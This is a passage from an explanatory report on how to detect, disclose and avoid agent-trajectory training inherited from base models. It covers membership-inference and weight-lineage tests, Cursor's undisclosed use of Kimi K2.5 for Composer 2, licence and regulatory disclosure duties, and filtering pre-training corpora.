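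A model that scores zero may still have most of the skill. The Nemotron 3 Super base was one of the five that solved nothing. On another set of software tasks, Yu and colleagues gave it a successful agent's run up to the decisive step and let it continue. It finished 34.6 per cent of the tasks with up to 32 attempts. However, the steps it was given included examples of how to use the tools and had already completed much of the work.

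Some scores of zero result from technical faults rather than the model's ability. In these experiments, one model scored zero while the server was overloaded and 34.7 per cent on a clean rerun. The software had recorded the failed requests as ordinary failed attempts, so the output showed no sign of the fault.

A simpler test, which needs no harness, is to write a tool description and a request in a chat layout, let the base model continue the text many times, and count how often it produces a valid call. A model that ends its turn after the call has probably trained on text where a tool's reply comes from outside. If it instead invents the reply, that isn't evidence against agent data, because mid-training without loss masking would teach it to generate tool replies as well.

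A valid tool call is, on its own, weak evidence that a base model has seen agent data. Programming documentation is full of function calls, and developers publish examples of tool use in tutorials and bug reports. A model could also learn to make such calls from instruction data that contains no tools, combined with general knowledge of code.

A base model can also fail this test even after a lot of agent training, because developers format their agent data differently. A tester who tried only one company's chat template might miss a model trained on MidTool's plain layout or AgentFounder's numbered options.

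A tester who has the weights can look for traces of the special markers in them. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. If a marker for tool calls never appeared in the training text, training would have barely changed its input embedding, which should look much like those of other unused tokens, while the embedding of a marker that appeared often should look different. This works even for markers inside masked text, since the model still uses them to predict what follows.

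A trained tool-call marker would be good evidence that the training text contained tool calls in the developer's format, though not that it contained long agent runs. An untrained marker rules out only text that used that marker. The marker's presence in the vocabulary isn't evidence either way, because developers often give the base and the finished model the same vocabulary.

### How often would these tests be wrong?

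Checking whether a test for agent data works requires models whose training history is known. K2-Horizon is the best starting point because it has six models with checkpoints from before and after training on agent data. A useful test should flag the later checkpoints but not the earlier ones.

This would show whether a test can work, but it would leave the error rate very uncertain. Suppose a test correctly clears all six of the earlier checkpoints. If its true false-positive rate is $f$, and the six results are independent, the chance of this happening is $(1-f)^6$. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives

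$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/6} \approx 0.39$$

A test that wrongly flags 39 per cent of clean models would still correctly clear all six about one time in twenty. To rule out a false-positive rate above 5 per cent with the same confidence, a tester would need to run the test on about 60 clean models without a mistake. Testing more checkpoints from the same six training runs wouldn't help much, because checkpoints from the same run are too similar to count as independent.

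A test could also separate K2-Horizon's before-and-after checkpoints perfectly without detecting agent data, because mid-training added longer documents, chat and instruction data as well. NVIDIA's copies with and without agent traces would be a better check, since they differ only in their mid-training mix.

### Searching for particular records

Membership inference asks whether a given record was in a model's training data. The simplest version relies on the fact that training lowers the loss on the text the model trains on. But an easy record also has a low loss, whether or not the model has seen it. A better version compares the model with a reference model that hasn't seen the record:

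$$s(x) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reference}}(x) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}(x)$$

A high score means the model predicts record $x$ better than the reference model does. The tester should score the agent's own turns in a trajectory separately from the tool outputs, because a developer who masked those outputs never trained the model to produce them.

Detection is difficult because one pass over a record, among trillions of other tokens, usually has a tiny effect. Suppose it raises the average score by 0.05 standard deviations. Given one record the model trained on and one it didn't, a tester who picked the higher score would be right about 51.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. Repetition makes detection easier, but NVIDIA's model saw most of its traces only about once.

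Testing a whole dataset works much better, because the small effects add up. If a tester compares $n$ suspected records with $n$ similar records that the model can't have seen, the expected difference in standard errors is

$$z = \frac{\delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

where $\delta$ is the effect of training on the average score and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. With the same effect of 0.05 and 5,000 records in each group, about the size of the SWE-smith set used with Kimi-Dev, $z$ is 2.5. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

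But the same sum magnifies any other difference between the groups. If the suspected records are easier for the model by 0.05 standard deviations because they involve more popular software, $z$ is also 2.5, and the tester gets a statistically significant false positive. The comparison group needs to match the suspected records in harness, date, type of task and the model that generated them. A dataset's owner can arrange this by holding back a random part before publishing the rest, but other people usually can't.

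The larger obstacle is that outsiders can test only for records they have. They can test for SWE-smith, which is public, but not for the unpublished trajectories behind GLM-4.5 and K2-Horizon. A negative result can therefore rule out, at most, the dataset that was tested.

Exact recall gives the strongest evidence. A tester can give the model the start of a trajectory and see whether it continues with details that nobody could guess, such as a long random identifier. One clear match is hard to explain unless the model was trained on that record or a copy of it. A failed test is only weak evidence that the record was absent, since models memorise a small part of their training data. Loss masking also removes some of the best test cases, because random identifiers and timestamps tend to appear in tool outputs, which masking excludes from the training loss.

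### Proving which model it came from

Outsiders have a much better chance of proving that one model descends from another. The order of the hidden units within a layer of a neural network is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change the function the network computes. Two models trained from separate random starts would therefore have similar units in the same positions only by chance. A fine-tuned copy has units similar to the original's in the same positions, because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly.

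To turn this into a statistical test, a tester measures how similar the units in matching positions are in the two models. The tester then shuffles one model's units $N$ times and repeats the measurement. If $k$ of the shuffled versions are at least as similar as the original, the probability of such a close match between independently trained models is at most about

$$p = \frac{k+1}{N+1}$$

If none of 999 shuffles matches the original, $p$ is 0.001. Declaring two models related only when this happens keeps false positives to about one in a thousand unrelated pairs, as long as neither the random start nor the training favoured particular positions.

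The test can miss a relationship if the downstream developer has shuffled the units to hide it or has changed the architecture. A tester can try to match up the units first, but then even unrelated models are likely to show some similarity, so the simple formula no longer applies. Many products keep their weights private, which leaves the tester only the model's outputs to compare. The tester may then mistake a model that imitates another's answers for one that shares its weights.

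The shuffling test works whatever data the two models trained on, so it reveals nothing about that data. Suppose a tester proves that a company's contract summariser descends from Qwen3-8B-Base. The tester would know to ask Alibaba whether that base saw agent trajectories, but Alibaba doesn't document this. Descent from the GLM-4.5 base would be more informative, but only because Zhipu has reported what it did.

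A tester who knows that a summariser was built on K2-Horizon would still have to identify the checkpoint. The checkpoints from before and after the agent data belong to the same training run, so a summariser built on either would be related to both. The tester would have to find the checkpoint with weights closest to the summariser's, then look up its training stage in the K2 Team's records.

Agent behaviour can also pass between models that share no weights. K2-Horizon, for example, was trained partly on Kimi K3's output. A lineage test would correctly show that the two models share no weights, but it would not detect that K2-Horizon had learned agent behaviour from Kimi K3.

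## What do developers disclose about the base they built on, and what must they?

Customers mostly depend on a model's developer to tell them what agent data it was trained on, because tests rarely reveal this. Some developers don't even name the model they started from. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, didn't name the base model when it launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026.

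### The Composer 2 launch

In its launch post, *Introducing Composer 2* (19 March 2026), Cursor attributed the model's better scores to "our first continued pretraining run", which it said gave "a far stronger base" for reinforcement learning. The post doesn't mention another company's model, so a reader could easily conclude that Cursor had made the base itself.

Within hours of Composer 2's launch, a developer called Fynn found evidence of its undisclosed base model. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a local debugging program and read the identifier of the requested model, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The first part looks like Kimi K2.5 with added reinforcement learning, and "0317" is probably a date two days before the launch. In The Decoder's account, *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*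 (2026), Kimi employees instead made the discovery by examining the model.

Cursor soon confirmed the connection. The identifier alone had not proved it, because engineers sometimes leave old names on new weights. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, one of Cursor's founders, called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promised to fix this for the next model.

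Moonshot sided with Cursor in a public reply, reproduced by Willison (2026). It said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation" and that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership".

Cursor had avoided the same question before. When it launched Composer 1 in October 2025, it didn't say in the announcement whether it had trained the model from scratch, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in *Composer*. Someone asked the Cursor researcher Sasha Rush whether the model was a fine-tune of an open-source base, and Rush replied, "Our primary focus is on RL post-training."

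Cursor failed to disclose who had done the earlier part of Composer's training. It never suggested that the model lacked agent training, since it has always sold Composer as an agent. One statement from the launch shows how a claim about a company's own training can sound like a claim about the whole model. The Decoder reports that Sanger told Bloomberg the model had trained exclusively on code, and that this narrow focus had allowed Cursor to build a smaller, cheaper model that "won't be able to write poems."

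This may be a fair description of Cursor's own training, but Moonshot had already trained the weights on roughly 30 trillion tokens of general text, code and images. Moonshot also chose the model's size, since Composer 2 has the same 1.04 trillion parameters as K2.5.

### Which checkpoint did Cursor start from?

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published later in March, names Kimi K2.5 as the "base model" but doesn't specify whether Cursor started from weights saved before or after Moonshot's post-training.

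Composer 2 almost certainly started from a model that Moonshot had already trained as an agent with reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the new model uses "the same open-source checkpoint as Composer 2", and *Kimi K2.5* says Moonshot released its "post-trained checkpoints". The remaining possibility is that Moonshot privately gave Cursor an earlier checkpoint, which Cursor loosely described as open-source.

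Cursor compared three candidates on internal tests:

| Candidate | Coding knowledge (higher is better) | State tracking (lower is better) | Loss on Cursor's code (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81M |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11M |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75M |

The knowledge test consists of questions that earlier Composer models could answer only by searching the web or reading a library's source code. In the state-tracking test, the model reconstructs a file after many edits, and the score is the average number of characters by which it misses. The last column adds up the model's loss over Cursor's private codebase, which none of the candidates should have seen.

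DeepSeek-V3.2 did best on two of the three tests, but Cursor chose K2.5 for its generally strong results and for practical reasons, including how efficiently it ran on Cursor's infrastructure.

Cursor deliberately ignored coding-agent benchmarks when it chose K2.5. Its researchers argue that these benchmarks predict the final result less well, because agentic skills "can drastically change during the RL stage". Cursor apparently didn't choose K2.5 for its agent training, but inherited that training anyway. Choosing another candidate wouldn't have avoided this, since the finished versions of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had also been through agent post-training.

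### Does a quarter of the compute mean a quarter of the skill?

Robinson's figure makes the Kimi base sound like a minor ingredient. To see what it measures, let $C_{\text{up}}$ be the compute that Moonshot spent on the weights and $C_{\text{own}}$ the compute that Cursor added. The upstream share is

$$s = \frac{C_{\text{up}}}{C_{\text{up}} + C_{\text{own}}}$$

For Composer 2, $s$ is about 0.25, so Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's product page, *Composer*, puts the company's own share of the compute at 85 per cent, so $s$ is 0.15 and Cursor used about 5.7 times as much as Moonshot.

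Both models started from the same checkpoint, but if Cursor counted compute the same way each time, the upstream share fell by two fifths. Cursor could reduce $s$ further just by training longer, and this wouldn't necessarily remove any skill or habit that came with K2.5.

The Decoder reports the figure as a quarter of the *pretraining*, which is hard to believe. K2.5 had trained on about 30 trillion tokens, so Cursor would have had to train on about 90 trillion more. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) and VentureBeat both report that Robinson was talking about compute rather than pretraining.

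Most of Cursor's compute therefore probably went into reinforcement learning, where much of it is used to generate attempts at tasks. Each Composer attempt can involve hundreds of actions, and the model may learn little from it beyond whether it went well. The model may therefore learn less per unit of compute than it would in pre-training.

Cursor's own benchmark results are more informative. The table gives K2.5's score in Cursor's harness, the score Moonshot reported, and Composer 2's score.

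| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, Cursor's harness | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | Not reported | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |

Composer 2 improves on K2.5 most on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions and ran in the harness it had used for training. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scores only 0.7 points higher than Moonshot reported for K2.5. K2.5 scored between 59 and 99 per cent of Composer 2's score, depending on the benchmark and harness, although it accounted for only a quarter of the compute.

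These percentages don't measure inherited skill either. Cursor's reinforcement learning might have taught a weaker base the same things, in which case the inherited skill made little difference to the final score. To find out, someone would have to apply Cursor's training to a version of K2.5 without Moonshot's agent training and compare the results, but Moonshot hasn't released such a checkpoint.

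Cursor has some evidence that its training added new skill. During reinforcement learning, Composer 2 improved both on its average attempt and on the best of several attempts. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems and not just favouring ones it could already use. As with NVIDIA's pass@k results, greater reliability could also explain the improvement, but the improvement is better evidence of new skill than the compute share.

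The argument also fails when agent data is only a small share of the base model's training. Agent traces made up a tenth of NVIDIA's mid-training blend, for example, but produced most of the gain on SWE-bench Verified.

### Tenet and Inkling

Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* names Kimi K3 as the base model in its opening paragraphs, and Fireworks AI's *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work* repeats this. Moonshot AI gives the launch date as 20 August, about five months after Cursor's embarrassment.

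Harvey disclosed much more about its own training. It gave the model about 1,750 legal tasks, each with client documents and a marking scheme written by experts, and used reinforcement learning to reward good work. It used a method called LoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead of adjusting K3's weights directly. The training took around 150 GPUs and two months, presumably a small fraction of what Moonshot needed to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model.

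After this modest amount of training, Tenet fully completed almost twice as many unseen tasks from Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark as K3 did, an increase of nine percentage points. So the compute share can understate the downstream developer's contribution as well as the upstream developer's.

Some of the performance comes from neither company's training. On the corporate-law part of APEX Agents, a benchmark of professional tasks, K3's published score was 58.8 per cent. Harvey ran the same model in its own harness and got 67.5 per cent. A compute share doesn't capture an improvement like this, because the weights didn't change.

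Harvey also names the other models it used. Kimi K2.6 graded Tenet's attempts, and separate experiments used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and a Qwen model. Harvey reports that GLM-5.2 came with a habit of delegating too little of the document review to its sub-agents, which further training largely corrected. Few developers report an inherited agent habit so plainly, although Harvey had a good reason to, since fixing it was one of its results.

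Harvey doesn't explain what Moonshot trained K3 on, and probably doesn't know in detail. Naming the base lets a customer look up the upstream developer's report, which helps a lot with a base like K2-Horizon but much less with K3.

Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, built its Inkling model from scratch but used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training. The inheritance it had to disclose therefore came through training data rather than a base model's weights.

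In *Inkling architecture benchmark notes*, Raschka places this data in supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training. Most of the post-training compute went into the reinforcement learning that followed, which generated more than 30 million attempts. Fine-tuning used a small part of the compute, but it shaped the model that made the first of those attempts.

Inkling's weights were "built from scratch", but, like K2-Horizon, the model learned partly from a Kimi model's output. Neither Axios nor Raschka says whether that output included tool calls, so Inkling could have learned from it to act as an agent or only to answer questions in a certain way.

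Inkling is an open-weight model, so other companies can build on it in turn. A company that fine-tunes it for contract summaries could correctly say that its base wasn't a Chinese model, even though the weights it ships had learned from one.

Cursor kept Sanger's promise and named K2.5 as the base when it launched Composer 2.5. However, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an overview in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, lists Composer 2.5's additional pre-training and fine-tuning data as undisclosed.

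Cursor also announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using the two companies' "combined data and training techniques". Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product took the name Grok Build on 30 November. If the combined data includes Composer's past sessions, the new model could learn some of K2.5's habits without sharing any of its weights.

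### What the Kimi licences require

Moonshot's licences require some companies to name the base model they built on. According to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Moonshot introduced the rule with Kimi K2 in July 2025 by adding a paragraph to the permissive MIT licence. Under the K2.5 version, quoted in the forum thread *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must "prominently display" the name "Kimi K2.5" in their user interface. The rule also covers products that use "derivative works", which would include a fine-tuned model.

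Investors valued Cursor at $29.3 billion, so it very probably earned more than $20 million a month. VentureBeat suggests Cursor may not have met the attribution requirement at first. But Moonshot called the arrangement authorised, and a private agreement between Moonshot and Fireworks could have replaced the public terms. Outsiders can't tell whether Cursor broke the licence without seeing that agreement.

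The licence for *Kimi K3* keeps the same thresholds but exempts companies that use the model through "certified inference partners". If Fireworks is one of these partners, Harvey had no duty to display K3's name, however large its revenue. The exemption also allows a large company to build a popular product on K3 through such a partner without disclosing the base model.

The K3 licence probably doesn't cover models that only learned from K3's outputs. It defines the "Software" as the weights, code, configuration files and documentation, and mentions outputs separately. Under similar terms, a company in Thinking Machines' position could train on Kimi's outputs without displaying the Kimi name.

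Many other open-weight models have less demanding licences. Inkling and Alibaba's Qwen3 models use Apache 2.0, which requires anyone who passes on the weights to include the licence text and keep existing notices. A company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access doesn't pass on the weights, so its customers may never see a notice.

Even where the Kimi attribution rule applies, it requires developers to disclose only the name of the base model. A product that displayed "Kimi K2.5" on every screen would comply without mentioning the computer-use trajectories in K2.5's pre-training.

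### What the EU AI Act requires of companies that modify a model

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, anyone who provides a general-purpose AI model in the EU must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission set an indicative threshold for when this happens, which is when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

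By Robinson's figure, Cursor used three times as much compute as Moonshot had, or nine times the threshold. That figure made the Kimi base sound minor, but if it is right, Cursor would count as a model provider under EU law. Cursor could try to argue that Composer isn't a general-purpose model, because the guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks.

Most companies that fine-tune open-weight models fall far below the one-third threshold. Suppose a company trains Qwen3-8B-Base on 0.1 billion tokens of contracts and summaries. Alibaba trained that base on 36 trillion tokens, so the company would need to train on more than 12 trillion to pass the threshold, about 120,000 times what it used. It has no duty to publish a training summary for the model, even though nearly everything the model can do comes from Alibaba's training.

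A company above the threshold has to describe only its own modification. The Commission's template for the summary, also from July 2025, has an entry for the model being modified. If Cursor had filled in the template for its launch, it would have had to name Kimi K2.5. A reader would then need Moonshot's summary to learn about the data behind K2.5.

The template also covers synthetic data, including which general-purpose models generated it. An upstream developer that used GLM-4.6 to write agent trajectories would therefore have to name that model. But the template has no separate entry for agent trajectories, so the developer could accurately report "synthetic text" without revealing that the text showed an agent using tools.

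The duty to provide a summary began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the EU market have until August 2027 to comply. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 both came out before the duty began, so their developers may not have to provide one yet.

Another part of Article 53 is better suited to finding agent data, because it requires providers to give companies that build their model into a product information about its training data, including the type of data and where it came from. A downstream developer could use this to ask directly about agent trajectories. However, the Act exempts free and open-source models unless they pose a systemic risk, a category meant for the most powerful models, so the duty doesn't apply to many of the models that downstream developers download.

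K3 may not qualify for the exemption, because its licence requires large model-hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. If it doesn't qualify, Moonshot would have to give companies such as Harvey more information about K3 than it has to give users of a smaller model under an ordinary open-source licence. Harvey would not have to publish that information.

### What California requires about synthetic data

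California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to people in California, whether free or paid, to post a high-level summary of their training datasets online. The law also treats a company that substantially modifies a system as a developer, and fine-tuning can count as such a modification. The law has no compute threshold, so a company that fine-tunes a base on contract summaries could have to publish a description of its training data even if the EU rules would require nothing from it.

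The law lists twelve items to include, among them the sources of the datasets, the approximate number of data points and whether the data contains personal information. The last item is whether the developer used synthetic data generation. The developer may choose whether to explain what the synthetic data was for, and doesn't have to name the model that generated it.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* shows how little disclosure AB 2013 can produce. Its headings closely follow the items in the law, but the section "Use of Synthetic Data" contains only one sentence, confirming that the company "generates and uses synthetic data" in developing its services. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found "almost nothing of interest" in the document. News coverage of the launch gave more information about Kimi K2.5's contribution.

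AB 2013 is also unclear about inherited data. It covers data "used by the developer" to train the system. A company that downloaded a base model could argue that Alibaba or Zhipu used the pre-training data, so the company's own summary need only describe the contracts. But the system it sells wouldn't exist without the earlier training, and a summary limited to contracts would omit nearly all the text used to train it. The narrower reading seems to fit the wording better, and it would keep the upstream agent data out of the company's summary.

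If a California regulator adopted the broader reading, the company would still have to find out what the upstream developer had used in training. For a base like Qwen3, it couldn't learn from the published report whether that included agent trajectories.

### How US consumer law treats unsupported claims

US consumer law does not generally require companies to publish a model's history, but it applies when they make claims about their products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive marketing, which it defines as a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so a claim can be unlawful even if nobody has proved it false.

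In 2025 the FTC applied these rules to a claim about training data. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. It advertised the tool as 98 per cent accurate and told customers that its developers had used a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC, the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, and its accuracy on general text was 53 per cent. The settlement barred Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without reliable evidence.

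A company that advertised "no stage of this model's training used agent data" would be making a factual claim of the same kind. If the FTC asked for evidence, the company would have to produce something from the upstream developer, and a technical report with no mention of agent data might not be enough. Such an investigation could reveal that the upstream developer had used agent data, or at least that the company had never asked.

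Omissions are harder to judge. Cursor's launch post gave customers true information about its training but left out the base model. Whether that counts as deceptive depends partly on whether knowing the base would have affected their decision to buy. VentureBeat notes that government and business customers increasingly care where a product's components come from, especially when one is a Chinese model. Failing to mention inherited agent training would be harder to call deceptive for a product like Composer, whose customers want an agent, than for a summariser sold to an insurer that had asked for a model without agent training.

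## Can a downstream developer avoid or remove inherited agent training?

A downstream developer can avoid documented agent training by starting from a model with public training data or from a checkpoint saved before mid-training. Both options usually lower performance somewhat. Removing agent training from a checkpoint that already has it is harder to verify. Even after removal, the developer can't truthfully claim that no agent training was used in the model's lineage, because the upstream developer used the data.

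### Bases with public training data

Developers of "fully open" models publish their training data and code as well as the weights. DR Tulu, a web-research agent, comes with its training data and code, but *Project Greenhouse* (2026) doesn't count it as fully open because it started from an open-weight model whose pre-training data isn't fully available. Outsiders can check the agent training that DR Tulu's developers added, but not everything the base model learned before that.

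Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), doesn't have this gap. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and lists the sources for each stage of their training. The mid-training mix has 100 billion tokens from 24 sources, which fall into these groups:

| Type of text | Share of mid-training |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.5% |
| Code | 20.0% |
| Mathematics | 19.2% |
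| Questions and answers | 13.9% |
| Reasoning | 8.3% |
| Instructions | 6.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 5.0% |

Ai2 doesn't label any of the 24 sources as tool use or agent data. Several are called "reasoning traces", but these record a model thinking through a problem, which doesn't require tools.

The labels aren't enough to rule out tool calls, because Ai2 took many of these datasets from other organisations. When Ai2 searched the mix for benchmark questions, it found complete validation and test sets inside existing datasets. Much of this material was in Flan, a collection of instructions, and in NVIDIA's Nemotron data. Tool calls could have got in the same way, so a developer who wants to make a lineage claim should search at least the reasoning and instruction data, about 14 billion tokens.

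Agent data is "not documented" for both Kimi K2 and Olmo 3, but a developer can investigate Olmo 3 further because, according to Ai2, the released mixes include every token the models trained on. The web pages used in Olmo 3's pre-training come from crawls that ended in December 2024, when people had published far fewer agent logs than they have now.

Researchers can also use an open corpus to disprove a claim about a model's lineage. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a fully open 7-billion-parameter model from two research institutions in Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district. Its developers list agentic data as 1.5 per cent of the first mid-training stage, rising to 3.3 per cent of the last. Given the size of each stage, that is roughly 12 to 17 billion tokens, or about a quarter to a third of the trace tokens in NVIDIA's long run.

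Some of ZGCM-1's agentic data consists of complete software-engineering trajectories. The team also turned general agent records into examples that train the model to predict the next action from the situation so far, an approach it took from AgentFounder. Nobody who builds on the mid-trained checkpoint can truthfully claim that their model's lineage includes no agent training, but they can know this beforehand because the developer disclosed the data.

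Choosing Olmo 3 over a stronger open-weight model means giving up some performance, but how much depends on the product. In Ai2's tests, Qwen3-8B's base model beat the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 by 67.2 to 54.7 on mathematics and by 46.1 to 30.7 on code. Olmo 3 did better on two reading comprehension benchmarks that ask questions about a passage, scoring 71.5 against 57.2 on DROP and 93.5 against 89.2 on SQuAD. A company that summarises contracts might therefore lose little on short documents. Long documents are a bigger problem, because Olmo 3 scored 78.8 against Qwen3-8B's 90.3 at 32,000 tokens on RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts.

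Ai2 has since released more base models. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that scores slightly higher than Olmo 3 in mathematics and code. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, announces five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. A developer would need to check each model's mid-training data separately, because a clean result for Olmo 3 doesn't cover data that Ai2 added later.

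### Starting before mid-training

If the agent data arrived in mid-training, a developer can avoid it by starting from a checkpoint saved just before that stage. Few developers release such checkpoints, but the fully open projects do. ZGCM-1's developers published weights from the end of pre-training, and the sources they list for that stage include no agent category. The K2 Team published K2-Horizon checkpoints from every stage. For Olmo 3, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists the checkpoints used in its experiments, the last of which from pre-training is at step 1,413,814. At about 4.2 million tokens per step, that is 5.93 trillion tokens, the full length of the 7-billion-parameter model's pre-training. A developer can use the same calculation to confirm that a checkpoint comes from the stage its label suggests.

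*Olmo 3* gives the clearest picture of what an early checkpoint lacks, because Ai2 ran the same tests before and after mid-training.

| Test group | 7B before | 7B after | 32B before | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.5 | 59.8 | 48.4 | 69.7 |
| Code | 19.8 | 31.9 | 29.8 | 39.7 |
| Science, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.2 | 72.3 | 75.6 |
| Questions with written answers | 68.5 | 71.3 | 76.1 | 79.4 |

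The early checkpoints have nearly as much knowledge but are much worse at mathematics, especially the smaller one. They can also process only 8,192 tokens at a time, or about 6,000 words, which is too few for a long contract. Ai2 extended this limit to 65,536 tokens in a third stage, after mid-training.

The loss could be smaller for K2-Horizon, because the K2 Team included a lot of reasoning data in pre-training. *K2-Horizon* describes over 1.2 trillion tokens of mathematical solutions written by Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. But the team used different test procedures before and after mid-training, so its scores don't show how much performance a developer would lose by starting from an early checkpoint. The team also extended the context from 8,000 tokens to 512,000 during mid-training, so that developer would have to repeat the extension or accept the shorter context.

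A developer can recover most of the missing skill without agent data, since none of the listed sources behind Olmo 3's gains is agent data. They could search Ai2's public mix, drop anything doubtful, and mid-train an early checkpoint of ZGCM-1 or K2-Horizon on the rest. When Ai2 left the reasoning and instruction data out of an intermediate version of the mix, the mathematics score fell from 48.7 to 43.1 and the code score from 24.4 to 23.3. These losses are probably small enough for a cautious developer to leave out both kinds of data.

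### What would a filter have to catch?

A developer who trains on a public corpus can filter it first. Filtering does nothing for a checkpoint that has already trained on the text, so it helps only developers who train from scratch or add their own mid-training.

The simplest filter looks for signs of a tool call, such as special markers, tool definitions or the names of well-known harnesses. It would miss text in unfamiliar formats. Ai2, for example, removed the chat markers from one of Olmo 3's instruction datasets and joined the messages with blank lines. A search for markers might have missed any tool calls in those conversations. Singhal and colleagues collected traces from more than ten harnesses, so a filter written for one harness would miss many of the traces from the others.

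A filter that looks for the pattern of an agent's work has the opposite problem: it can flag human conversations that follow the same pattern. The K2 Team's pre-training data includes logs of Ubuntu IRC, chat channels where users of the Ubuntu operating system help each other. One person suggests a command, another runs it and pastes in the output, and the first suggests what to try next. The resulting log closely resembles an agent trajectory, but no AI agent took part and nobody wrote it to train one.

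A developer therefore has to decide what the filter is for:

| What the filter removes | What it leaves in | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Records of AI agents calling tools | First steps that nobody ran, pull requests rearranged to resemble agent runs, written instructions for agents | Much text built to teach tool use gets through |
| All text built to teach tool use | Ordinary pull requests, build logs and help forums | The text may not show why someone made it |
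| All text with an action, its result and a next action | Finished code and most prose | It removes a lot of useful software data |

The second definition fits the lineage claim best, but a program can't apply it from the text alone. A pull request rearranged by a language model may look much like one that a person wrote. The developer needs to know where each document came from, so the most reliable filter drops whole datasets made from agent runs, then searches the rest for any remaining agent data. This requires the kind of source list that Ai2 publishes.

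Stray records are easier to deal with than they sound, because a large corpus can lose some harmless text. Let $N$ be the number of tokens, $p$ the share that is agent data, $r$ the share of agent data the filter catches and $f$ the share of other text it removes by mistake. Then

$$\text{agent tokens left} = Np(1-r), \qquad \text{harmless tokens lost} = N(1-p)f$$

Suppose one token in 100,000 of Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion pre-training tokens comes from agent logs. A filter that catches 99 per cent of them, and wrongly removes 0.1 per cent of everything else, leaves about 0.6 million agent tokens, as much text as 15 average trajectories in NVIDIA's corpus. The filter also removes 5.9 billion harmless tokens. That is about a hundred times as much as the agent text it removes, but only a thousandth of the corpus. Most of the harmless tokens removed would be software text, though, so the model's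 coding could suffer more than that fraction suggests.

Filters built for other purposes may already remove some agent text. When the K2 Team generated mathematical solutions with gpt-oss-120b, it discarded any that used the model's "commentary" channel. The model normally writes its function calls in that channel, so the rule would also have removed many stray tool calls.

### Would leaving the data out make a difference later?

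Someone who downloads a filtered model can fine-tune it on agent trajectories, which may undo the filtering. This matters to a developer who wants the model to stay weak at agent tasks. The nearest test concerns hazardous knowledge rather than agent skills. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) concludes in its full title that filtering pre-training data "builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight LLMs". Tamper-resistant means that people who have the weights can't easily undo the safeguards with further training.

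There are good reasons to doubt that this carries over to tool use. Hazardous knowledge consists of particular facts and procedures. A model that has never read them has to get them from somewhere, and a filter can often recognise them by their subject. The materials for *Deep Ignorance* include prompts that rewrite a scientific document as a lecture while keeping its technical terms and numerical data. The lecture looks very different from the original, but a filter that detects the subject could still catch it. Agent trajectories have no common subject for a filter to detect, since an agent can repair software or plan a dinner.

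Tool use also combines skills that a model learns from other text. To look up a meeting's location and then check the weather there, a model has to follow an instruction, copy a name and write a short piece of structured text. A filtered model would still learn all these skills from code and ordinary documents, so fine-tuning would only have to teach it to combine them.

In *daVinci-Dev*, a Qwen2.5 base with no documented agent data solved more than half of SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning on successful agent runs. Leaving agent data out of a base model's training can slow its later learning of agent skills, as in the Kimi-Dev experiments, but the trajectories used there are public, so anyone can train on them.

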